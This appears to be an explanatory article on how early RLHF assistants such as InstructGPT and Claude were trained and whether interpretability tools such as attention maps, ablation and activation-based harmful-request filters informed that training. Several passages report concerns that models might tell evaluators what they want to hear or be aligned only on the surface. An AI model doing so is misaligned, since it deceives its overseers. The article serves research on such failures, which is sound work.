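# Transformer interpretability when RLHF was first put into products, 2019–2022

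## How RLHF products were trained, and what is inside a transformer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that are scored highly by a second model, trained to predict human preferences. Between 2019 and 2022 it moved from research into products. OpenAI used it to develop InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, used it in the work that led to its assistant Claude. These systems are large language models, programs that write text one piece at a time. They are also transformers, the dominant type of neural network in the field in those years. Over the same period, researchers were building interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what a network computes between its input and its output. Did any of those tools inform the training of the first RLHF products, or could they have?

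RLHF dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 then used it to train language models to continue text in a given style and write summaries.

### The InstructGPT recipe

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to adapt GPT-3, a model it had trained to predict the next word of internet text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to supply the human judgments.

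These labelers first wrote demonstrations, which were the responses a good assistant would give to prompts such as a request for a short story. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, meaning it continued training the model on a smaller and more specific body of text.

For the second step the labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36, and in each pair one response beat the other (OpenAI dropped ties). From the pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training minimized this loss:

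$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here *K* is the number of ranked responses, *x* the prompt, *y_w* the response the labeler preferred, *y_l* the other one and *r* the score. The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a labeler prefers the first response. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69, while a two-point lead for the preferred response raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13. Truth and harm affect the loss only through the labelers' preferences, and during training OpenAI told the labelers to put helpfulness to the user first.

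OpenAI used a single reward model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to train language models of every size. A version with 175 billion was less stable in training and would have needed far more computation to run. In cross-validation, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model's scores were a noisy summary of divided opinions.

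The third step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model received a prompt and wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses likelier. No human read these responses during the run, which lasted 256,000 episodes. A model under this kind of pressure can drift toward text that the reward model overrates, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model of step one:

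$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The two π terms are the probabilities that the new model and the supervised model give to the response. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which gives the KL penalty its name. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, a response that the new model was a thousand times more likely to give than the supervised model lost about 0.14 points of reward. Plain PPO also lowered the model's results on some public benchmarks, so OpenAI mixed in further training on GPT-3's original data. It called this variant PPO-ptx, and this is the model the paper calls InstructGPT.

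| Step | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Fine-tuning took far less compute than pretraining GPT-3. Compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days, where one is the work of a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Supervised tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, which together is less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. An interpretability method that needed 100 petaflop/s-days would have used more compute than both fine-tuning steps combined.

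RLHF had a large effect for the resources it required. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The method achieved these results without examining the network's internals, so a laboratory using it had no pressing commercial reason to study them.

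### Anthropic's version

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described how Anthropic was training assistants around the time of the first Claude. They worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters and called the reward model a preference model. They had no stage of training on human demonstrations and instead started from a model they had trained to behave as though its prompt contained a set of exemplary dialogues.

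Crowdworkers held conversations with this model and chose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful one, which gave the preference model examples of what to score low. The first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. An early preference model preselected the responses for a second batch, which added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harm.

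The last 22,000 comparisons came from RLHF models that Anthropic replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, it trained a new preference model on the fresh data. Researchers would have had only days to produce an interpretability result that could inform the next round. Anthropic's preference models were also much larger than OpenAI's, with up to 52 billion parameters, so a method that worked only on small networks would have been even less adequate for them.

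### What shipped, and when

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the paid interface through which developers call its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. Earlier versions, which had learned from demonstrations alone, had been in beta since January 2021.

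According to a footnote in the announcement, the models on the API were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method from the one in the paper. OpenAI later published details, which *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) repeats. The company trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the InstructGPT models then on the API, with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It did not apply PPO to them. Many outsiders had assumed that it did, and *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a correction on the forum LessWrong, admits the same mistake. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment team, said in reply to a question that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those were PPO models, RLHF shaped the product indirectly.

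*How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, a post by Scale, which supplied the human feedback, reports that text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, was the first API model OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model. A tool for inspecting reward models therefore might not have applied to the January 2022 product, though it would have applied to the research behind it.

OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT* on 30 November 2022. The company had trained the chatbot with the InstructGPT methods and some new dialogue data, starting from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022.

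The date of the first Claude is less exact. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says it was trained in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, says training finished that summer, about three months before ChatGPT was released. The two accounts may refer to different stages of the same work, and both say Anthropic held the model back for safety research. Anthropic released Claude publicly on 14 March 2023 with *Introducing Claude* (2023), after some months of trials with partner companies.

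An interpretability tool that would have changed how a model was trained had to be available before training, while one that would have checked or filtered the finished model only had to be available by release. OpenAI had little time between training and release, but Anthropic had a trained Claude for most of a year before releasing it.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. What happens next is easiest to follow in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector at each token position is the start of a running sum, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in:

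$$x_0 = W_E\,t, \qquad x' = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x')$$

The matrix *W_E* maps token *t* to its starting vector. Each *h* is an attention head, and *m* is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Each transformer block applies the second operation and then the third, and GPT-3 has 96 blocks.

Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for every token so far, including the current one, and the weights add up to one. It then copies a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions into the current token's stream. At the word "she", for instance, a head might copy information from a woman's name ten words earlier. A head uses separate parameters to determine which positions it reads from and what it copies, so researchers can study either computation alone.

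MLP layers work on one position at a time and hold most of the network's weights. Each consists of neurons, which respond to the vector in the stream with varying strength and write a proportional output back. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has, so their outputs overlap and later layers have to read from that mixture. The stream's individual coordinates also have no natural meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single number read from the stream is therefore rarely informative, and a tool has to find the meaningful directions first.

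After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The program picks a token based on these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, vary with the input. Most interpretability tools of the period worked on activations. InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 only in the values of its weights. OpenAI's reward model also had the same structure, except that a layer that outputs one score replaced the unembedding. So a method for reading GPT-3's activations would have run on InstructGPT or its reward model with little change, although a finding about one network might not hold for another.

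### Where an interpretability result could have acted

The record of which tools laboratories used has gaps. A paper may leave out an internal check, and the footnote about the API models shows that the shipped product can differ from the published training method. A laboratory could have used a tool only if the method existed before the cut-off, worked on models of roughly the right size, and produced output that an engineer could act on. The kind of output needed depends on whether the tool would be used to choose data, shape the reward, test a checkpoint or filter at run time.

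InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why one should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few of their training prompts contained a false premise. To guide the choice of data, an interpretability tool would have had to confirm this or trace the fault to something else, and then pick out from tens of thousands of customer prompts the ones that labelers should work on next.

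Bai and colleagues published a case in which the preference model, which supplies the reward, failed badly. In a test pair about American presidential elections, one response admitted ignorance and the other gave a fluent explanation with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The preference model scored the false response far higher. Anthropic researchers had written the false response by hand, so it was unlike the model outputs in the training data, and the failure may overstate how often this happened in practice. But a tool that showed which features of the text had raised the score, perhaps the confident tone or the mention of a government website, could have guided the collection of new comparisons. To correct the reward directly, the tool would have had to return a number for each response with no human in the loop, 256,000 times in a run as long as InstructGPT's.

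A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. OpenAI chose among its supervised checkpoints by their reward-model scores, which predicted human ratings better than the usual measure of prediction error did. It had no comparable measure of honesty, because that requires comparing a model's output with what it internally represents as true. Ouyang and colleagues called their model "a big black box" and measured whether its statements were true instead. An interpretability tool used at this stage would have had to distinguish a checkpoint that lacks a fact from one that encodes the fact in its activations, when both give the same wrong answer. To justify delaying a release, it would also have needed a track record on cases where the answer was known.

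The products already included filters that ran while the model was in use. ChatGPT launched with OpenAI's Moderation API, which warned about or blocked some unsafe content. OpenAI expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. Bai and colleagues tried out-of-distribution detection, which flags requests unlike those in a reference set, and rejected most strange or harmful requests using few or no harmful examples for training. A filter built on interpretability would have had to judge every request before the user saw an answer, and catch cases that a classifier reading only the text would miss. Such a filter would not have required retraining the model, so even a method that appeared in late 2022 could have been added to Claude before its release.

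## What the laboratories recorded about looking inside their models

### Honesty and the "black box"

No step in the published InstructGPT method reads the model's activations. Ouyang and colleagues gave part of the reason when they called the model a "black box". They wanted it to be helpful, honest and harmless, but wrote that "we can't infer its beliefs", so they measured truthfulness instead of honesty.

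OpenAI measured InstructGPT's truthfulness in two ways. Labelers looked for invented information in tasks such as summarization, where everything in the response should come from the supplied text. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common human falsehoods, on which InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Neither test can show whether a model that answered wrongly had encoded the right answer.

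One of InstructGPT's published mistakes has this ambiguity. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed outcomes from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their instruction to labelers to reward humility, which may have taught the reward model to reward hedging. An engineer could test half of this suspicion without opening the network, by adding hedges to a few hundred good answers and checking whether the reward model's scores rise. Testing the other half, whether InstructGPT's activations encode the likely outcome, requires a method for reading them. To fix the problem, the team proposed collecting more training data from people trying to trip the model up.

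The team knew that other researchers had studied the insides of language models. Its survey of ways to reduce bias and toxicity lists causal mediation analysis, which traces an output to particular components; null-space projection, which removes a chosen direction from a model's internal vectors; and several methods of steering a model with a second, usually smaller one. Ouyang and colleagues used none of these in their pipeline, although they called combining RLHF with steering a promising path for future work.

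DeepMind ran into the same limit six months later with Sparrow, a dialogue agent built on a 70-billion-parameter language model and described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Human raters picked the best of several responses and also tried to make the agent break specific rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. DeepMind used both kinds of judgment for RLHF. The team borrowed the "helpful, honest and harmless" standard but replaced "honest" with "correct" because its methods did not address honesty directly. To make answers easier to check, it had Sparrow cite search results, and the cited evidence supported the answer to factual questions 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues wrote that other machinery "will be required" for honesty, and named interpretability and "eliciting latent knowledge", which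 means getting a model to report what it knows even where its training might favor a different answer.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues also left honesty mostly to later work. They expected techniques other than human feedback to be more effective and worried that their training might align models only "on the surface". All three laboratories had therefore identified a question about their assistants that behavior alone could not answer, and DeepMind had said in print that interpretability might help. Google's position on LaMDA, another dialogue model of 2022, is less clear. Both Bai and colleagues and Glaese and colleagues summarize its training as supervised learning from human ratings, but a rival's summary of a training method would probably not mention an internal check even if Google had run one.

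### A deletion test on OpenAI's moderation model

OpenAI recorded using an explanation method on a production model, though not on InstructGPT. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the lightweight transformer classifier that the company's Moderation API uses to score text for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. The team worried that the classifier reacted to the wrong words. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, so a model trained on them could learn to treat the phrase itself as hate.

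To find such phrases, Markov and colleagues took training examples and deleted tokens greedily until the classifier's score dropped below 0.8. The remaining fragment was roughly what the classifier had relied on. On average, this cut an example from 722 characters to 16. After checking the fragments against other companies' moderation tools and keyword lists, they estimated that about 97% were unsafe, so the classifier was mostly responding to the right thing. They read the other 3% by hand. In some, periods were adding to the score. Others were nearly as long as the original text, which suggested that the model had memorized it. Misspellings also confused the classifier.

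The team then changed the training data, adding synthetic examples to patch weaknesses that the deletion test and human testers had exposed. This is a documented case of an explanation method guiding the choice of data for a model in commercial use. The method works entirely from the outside, however. It needs only the text and the score, so it would work just as well on a network whose weights and activations were hidden. Its nearest relatives are the feature attribution methods, which score each input token by its contribution to the output. (Markov and colleagues called it "model probing", but it has nothing to do with the classifiers that interpretability researchers call probes.)

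OpenAI could have run the same test, a 2018 technique called input reduction, on InstructGPT's reward model, which also turns text into a score. The results would have been harder to interpret, because a reward model trained on general preferences also responds to grammar and completeness. Deleting words from a good answer would lower its score for reasons unrelated to the fault an engineer was looking for.

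### Anthropic's activation filter

Among the experiments on assistants, one in Bai and colleagues' April 2022 paper came closest to putting activations to practical use. Anthropic mainly defended against harmful requests by training the assistant to handle them in conversation. Stanislav Fort, one of the researchers, worked on an alternative, out-of-distribution detection. His detector rejected a request if the model's activations differed too much from those for ordinary requests for help, so in principle it could catch kinds of harm that nobody had anticipated. Bai and colleagues also suggested using the detector in products with a narrow purpose, such as a coding assistant that should stay off other topics.

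The first step is to run each helpful prompt through the model and record its activation vector *v* at one chosen layer. The vector has as many numbers as the residual stream has dimensions. From *N* such vectors the method computes a mean and a covariance matrix:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_i-\mu)(v_i-\mu)^T$$

The covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate and a measure of how strongly each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. A new prompt with activation vector *x* then receives a score called the Mahalanobis distance (strictly, the formula gives its square):

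$$\text{score}(x) = (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Unlike ordinary distance, this measure gives a deviation less weight in directions where helpful prompts vary more.

Suppose that a model had only two activations and that four helpful prompts gave the vectors (7, 7), (1, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 5). Their mean is (4, 4). Each coordinate has a variance of 5, and the covariance between the two is 4, because they tend to be high together and low together:

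$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}5 & -4\\ -4 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

A new prompt, A, has activations (7, 1). Both values occurred among the helpful prompts, but never in this combination. Another new prompt, B, has activations (13, 13), which fit the usual pattern but are far larger than anything in the data. The Mahalanobis distance is 18 for both, so it doesn't distinguish an unusual combination of values from unusually large values.

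Anthropic's variant, the *simplified relative* Mahalanobis distance, does separate them. It computes a second distance with a matrix that keeps the variances but sets every covariance to zero, and subtracts it from the first:

$$\text{score}(x) = (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

| Prompt | Activations | Distance, full covariance | Distance, variances only | Simplified relative score |
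|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 1) | 18 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| B | (13, 13) | 18 | 32.4 | −14.4 |

Of the two prompts, only A now looks suspicious. In Anthropic's tests, the new score beat the standard one at every layer of every model size. One possible reason is that harmless quirks of a prompt can make activations large, and the subtraction reduces the effect of size.

Fort tested the method on prompts held out from Anthropic's helpfulness and harm data. Fort measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen helpful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best result without any harmful examples was about 0.85, from the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

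Adding a few harmful examples helped more than using a larger model. In this version, Fort left the language model unchanged and trained a linear classifier, a probe in the usual sense, on its activations. He used all the helpful prompts and ten harmful ones, repeating the harmful ones to balance the two classes. The AUROC rose to 0.94 for the 52-billion-parameter model. A four-layer model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86 with ten harmful examples, about the same as the 52-billion-parameter model, 4,000 times its size, reached with none.

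| Model | Harmful examples in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 52 billion parameters | 0 | about 0.85 |
| 52 billion parameters | 10 | 0.94 |
| 13 million parameters | 10 | 0.86 |

Anthropic could have run such a filter with little extra computation, because the assistant has to compute its activations anyway and the filter only has to score them. The 13-million-parameter version could even have screened requests before they reached the assistant. The method was also available in time, since Anthropic published it almost a year before releasing Claude.

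Accuracy was a bigger obstacle. AUROC doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are, which affects how useful a filter is. If the scores of harmful and acceptable requests followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.94 could catch about 82% of harmful requests while wrongly rejecting 10% of acceptable ones. Markov and colleagues found that about 3.4% of randomly sampled text from OpenAI's production traffic fell into an undesired category. If the same share of 1,000 requests were harmful, the filter would stop 28 of the 34 harmful requests and 97 acceptable ones, so more than three-quarters of the requests it blocked would be acceptable.

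The test may also have overstated how well the method worked. The two groups of crowdworkers had different instructions, so a detector could succeed by picking up any difference between the tasks, such as the tone of someone trying to provoke a machine. Bai and colleagues noted that their preference models, which were trained to judge text, could also filter requests. They did not compare the two approaches, so nobody could tell whether the activations added anything to what the preference models would catch.

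The filter uses a network's internals but does not explain them. A high score means that a request is unusual for this model. It does not identify which components responded or what they computed, so it offers no guidance on how to retrain the assistant. The paper presents the filter as an experiment and does not report that Anthropic deployed it. The filter is also separate from the training process, in which Bai and colleagues considered "the only essential steps" to be collecting human feedback, preference modeling and RLHF.

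### People, tools and priorities

Most of OpenAI's interpretability specialists had left or moved to other work before InstructGPT shipped. Chris Olah led the company's interpretability research until he cofounded Anthropic, after a group of staff left at the end of 2020. Most interpretability research at OpenAI then stopped. Several members of Olah's team stayed, but by August 2022 most of them were working on other things. OpenAI then had about 30 researchers working on alignment and about 100 on making models more capable.

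OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) calls RLHF the main technique for aligning the company's deployed models. It lists several limitations of its plan, including too little emphasis on robustness and interpretability, which it calls "two areas OpenAI is currently underinvested in", and it invites specialists to apply for jobs. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote it, had all worked on InstructGPT and so knew OpenAI's alignment work first-hand.

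OpenAI expected that models might learn to tell human evaluators what they wanted to hear. It put its effort into training other models to help those evaluators, rather than into interpretability. In one summarization task, people found 50% more flaws when they had a model's written criticisms. Labelers can use such criticisms immediately, and the approach fits into the existing pipeline where humans compare responses. To compete for the same researchers, an interpretability method would have had to offer something comparable.

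Anthropic had both the specialists and the equipment to study large models. Ordinary software for reading activations doesn't work on a model too large for one graphics processor, or even one computer. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool Anthropic built to solve this problem. A researcher gives it the location of a saved model, and it starts the model on as many processors as necessary. The researcher can then attach a short piece of code to named points inside the network to record or overwrite the activations there. For example, a researcher can perform a simple ablation by setting a neuron to zero and observing what changes. Because the code runs alongside the model, a researcher can feed in millions of passages and keep only the ten that activate each neuron most, without moving large amounts of data.

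Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems, and its makers designed it to work with any model the company might train. It was in use by December 2021, months before Anthropic trained the first Claude, so a lack of access to activations did not keep interpretability out of Claude's training. Garcon's users still had to work out what to look for in the activations, which was the harder problem.

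Elhage and colleagues used the tool for essentially all their interpretability work and wrote that other teams had adopted it "for ad-hoc exploration of models". This is the closest the published record comes to showing that people outside the interpretability team looked inside Anthropic's models as part of their work. Elhage and colleagues did not name the other teams or report what they found. Yuntao Bai, Andy Jones and Jared Kaplan, who did much of the work on the assistant, are co-authors, so the people training the assistant at least knew about the tool.

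There is little record of expertise moving in the other direction. Olah, Nelson Elhage and Neel Nanda all co-wrote the April 2022 assistant paper, in which Bai and colleagues list what each person did. They credit Olah with discussions of alignment and help with research and evaluation infrastructure, Nanda with discussions of research priorities, and Elhage with pretraining and engineering. Fort's detection experiment is the only listed contribution that involves reading activations.

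Six days before it released Claude in March 2023, Anthropic described two kinds of safety research: "alignment capabilities", meaning new ways to train models to behave well, and "alignment science", meaning ways to find out whether they do. It put RLHF in the first group and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a network, in the second. It compared the groups to a blue team that builds defenses and a red team that looks for holes in them. Under this plan, interpretability would test a trained model and might one day give grounds for holding it back, but it would not supply the reward signal for training. Anthropic expected to rely on interpretability most if alignment proved fairly hard, which suggests that it saw the research more as preparation for later systems than as a tool for the first Claude.

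### What may have gone unpublished

These documents record only what the laboratories chose to publish. Anthropic said it generally kept its capabilities work private, and OpenAI promised to share alignment research "when it's safe to do so". Neither policy gave a strong reason to hide a success in interpretability. Anthropic was publishing both its interpretability research and its RLHF methods, and a result that joined the two would have been valuable publicity for a company founded on safety. OpenAI would have had a similar motive to publish because it was trying to recruit in the field.

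The lack of any mention of interpretability is stronger evidence against some uses than others. If a laboratory had built an interpretability score into the reward, or used one to select tens of thousands of prompts, it would have had to say so for anyone to reproduce the training. The published recipes describe neither, which is good evidence that the research models were trained without them. It is weaker evidence for the products, since OpenAI's first InstructGPT models on the API did not follow the published recipe exactly.

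Informal checks could have gone unrecorded. An engineer at Anthropic could have loaded a checkpoint into Garcon, compared its activations with the previous week's, found nothing alarming and moved on. A methods paper would be unlikely to mention such a check, especially if it changed no decision. Markov and colleagues reported their deletion test in detail, but that test had found faults to fix. Only the laboratories' internal records or the recollections of the people involved could establish how often anyone looked inside an assistant before its release.

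## Observation: attention patterns, single neurons and the logit lens

The simplest way to study a transformer is to run it on some text and look at the numbers it computes. Before OpenAI released InstructGPT, researchers were already plotting attention patterns, collecting the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron, and converting the activations of middle layers into words. These methods need little compute and no labeled data, so a laboratory could have applied them to any model it had trained.

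### How to read an attention map

An attention map is a grid of one head's weights. Each row stands for the token that is gathering information, and each column for a token it might gather from. The head computes three vectors at every position: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and the head's output at position *i*, are:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^T k_j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^T k_l)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

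If the row for "barked" has 0.9 in the column for "dog", the value vector at "dog" has a weight of 90% in the head's output at "barked".

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) systematically examined attention maps from BERT, a 2018 Google transformer that fills in missing words and, unlike GPT-3, can use the words on both sides of a gap. Its base version has 144 attention heads. For each head and each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as a prediction of which words are grammatically linked. They scored these predictions against annotated newspaper text and compared them with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

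| Grammatical relation | Best head | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Another head was fairly good at coreference, or finding the earlier phrase that a word such as "she" refers to. It picked a correct phrase 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a simple rule-based program and 27% for always picking the nearest candidate. BERT's training included no grammatical labels, so the heads learned these patterns from plain text. The table makes the heads look better than they were overall, since it shows the best of 144 heads for each relation, and no single head did well across all of them.

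Large attention weights can also have little effect on a model's predictions. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues estimated that changing these weights slightly would hardly change BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply. The direct-object head, for example, mostly attended to it from words that were not nouns.

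### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Many researchers had presented attention maps as explanations. If a model called a film review negative and its attention was on "waste", they took "waste" to be the reason. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this idea on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. Each network had one attention layer, which took an attention-weighted average of the word vectors and passed it to a final classifier.

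"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on deleting the word. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the words in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey.

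They then searched for a different set of weights, α′, that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search was:

$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha',\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \big|\hat{y}_c(\alpha') - \hat{y}_c(\alpha)\big| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two distributions are, from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. In a two-class task, the constraint keeps the predicted probabilities *ŷ* within one percentage point of the original. For many inputs, the search got close to the maximum JSD. In one negative review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01.

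This can happen because a recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer. If the vectors at "waste" and "was" both already encode that the review is negative, it hardly matters which one gets more attention. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention correlated much better with the gradients, at about 0.65 on film reviews. A transformer also mixes information between positions at every layer, so it could have the same problem.

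Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. They also objected that the search had changed the attention weights directly, one review at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce the altered weights. On two news datasets, making all the weights equal barely lowered accuracy, so those datasets could not settle the question.

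They therefore trained a whole network to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. This worked, though the resulting attention maps differed less from the original's than those from the one-at-a-time search. Next they tested whether each map carried useful information by giving its weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. The F1 scores below combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

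| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original attention weights were much more useful than the alternatives. They reflected real information about which words matter, even though the prediction did not depend on that exact pattern. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction should be cautious.

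Neither paper tested a transformer. The result may also depend on the task, because *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the trained-adversary method failed to produce different attention maps. Still, the dispute is relevant to RLHF because a reward model resembles these classifiers. If an engineer had mapped the attention of Anthropic's preference model on the false answer about presidential electors, a large weight on "270" would have been a reason to test whether that number raised the score, but would not have established that it did.

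### Which heads can a model do without?

Removing heads is a more direct test of which ones matter. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied a translation model whose encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 48 heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates, so the model kept a head only if it improved translation enough to outweigh the penalty. With 10 heads left, English–Russian translation lost just 0.15 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, a model with 4 heads stayed within 0.25 points of the full model.

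The heads that survived longest mostly had a recognizable function, such as attending to the neighboring word or linking a verb to its object. This supports the practice of reading attention maps, since the patterns people could name belonged to heads important to the model's performance. But as the number of heads shrank, some that had tracked position also began to track syntax, so a label given to a head at one point in training might be wrong later.

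In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from trained models without retraining them. Of the 96 encoder heads in a large translation model, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and in half of those cases the translations improved. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of all heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance noticeably fell. These proportions are lower than those Voita and colleagues reported, probably in part because the remaining weights had no chance to adapt. Some layers did need more than one head. Reducing the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer to a single head lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU points.

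A model can sometimes lose an active head without harm because other heads can do the same work. An engineer who removed a suspicious head from an assistant and saw no change would not know whether the head was irrelevant or other heads had done its work. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads, too many to test every combination. The practical benefit that Michel and colleagues measured was speed. BERT ran up to 17.5% faster with half its heads removed.

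### Reading neurons by their strongest examples

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, keep the passages that activate the neuron most and look for something they share. Much of the hope for this approach came from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI (2017). They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit turned out to track whether the review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

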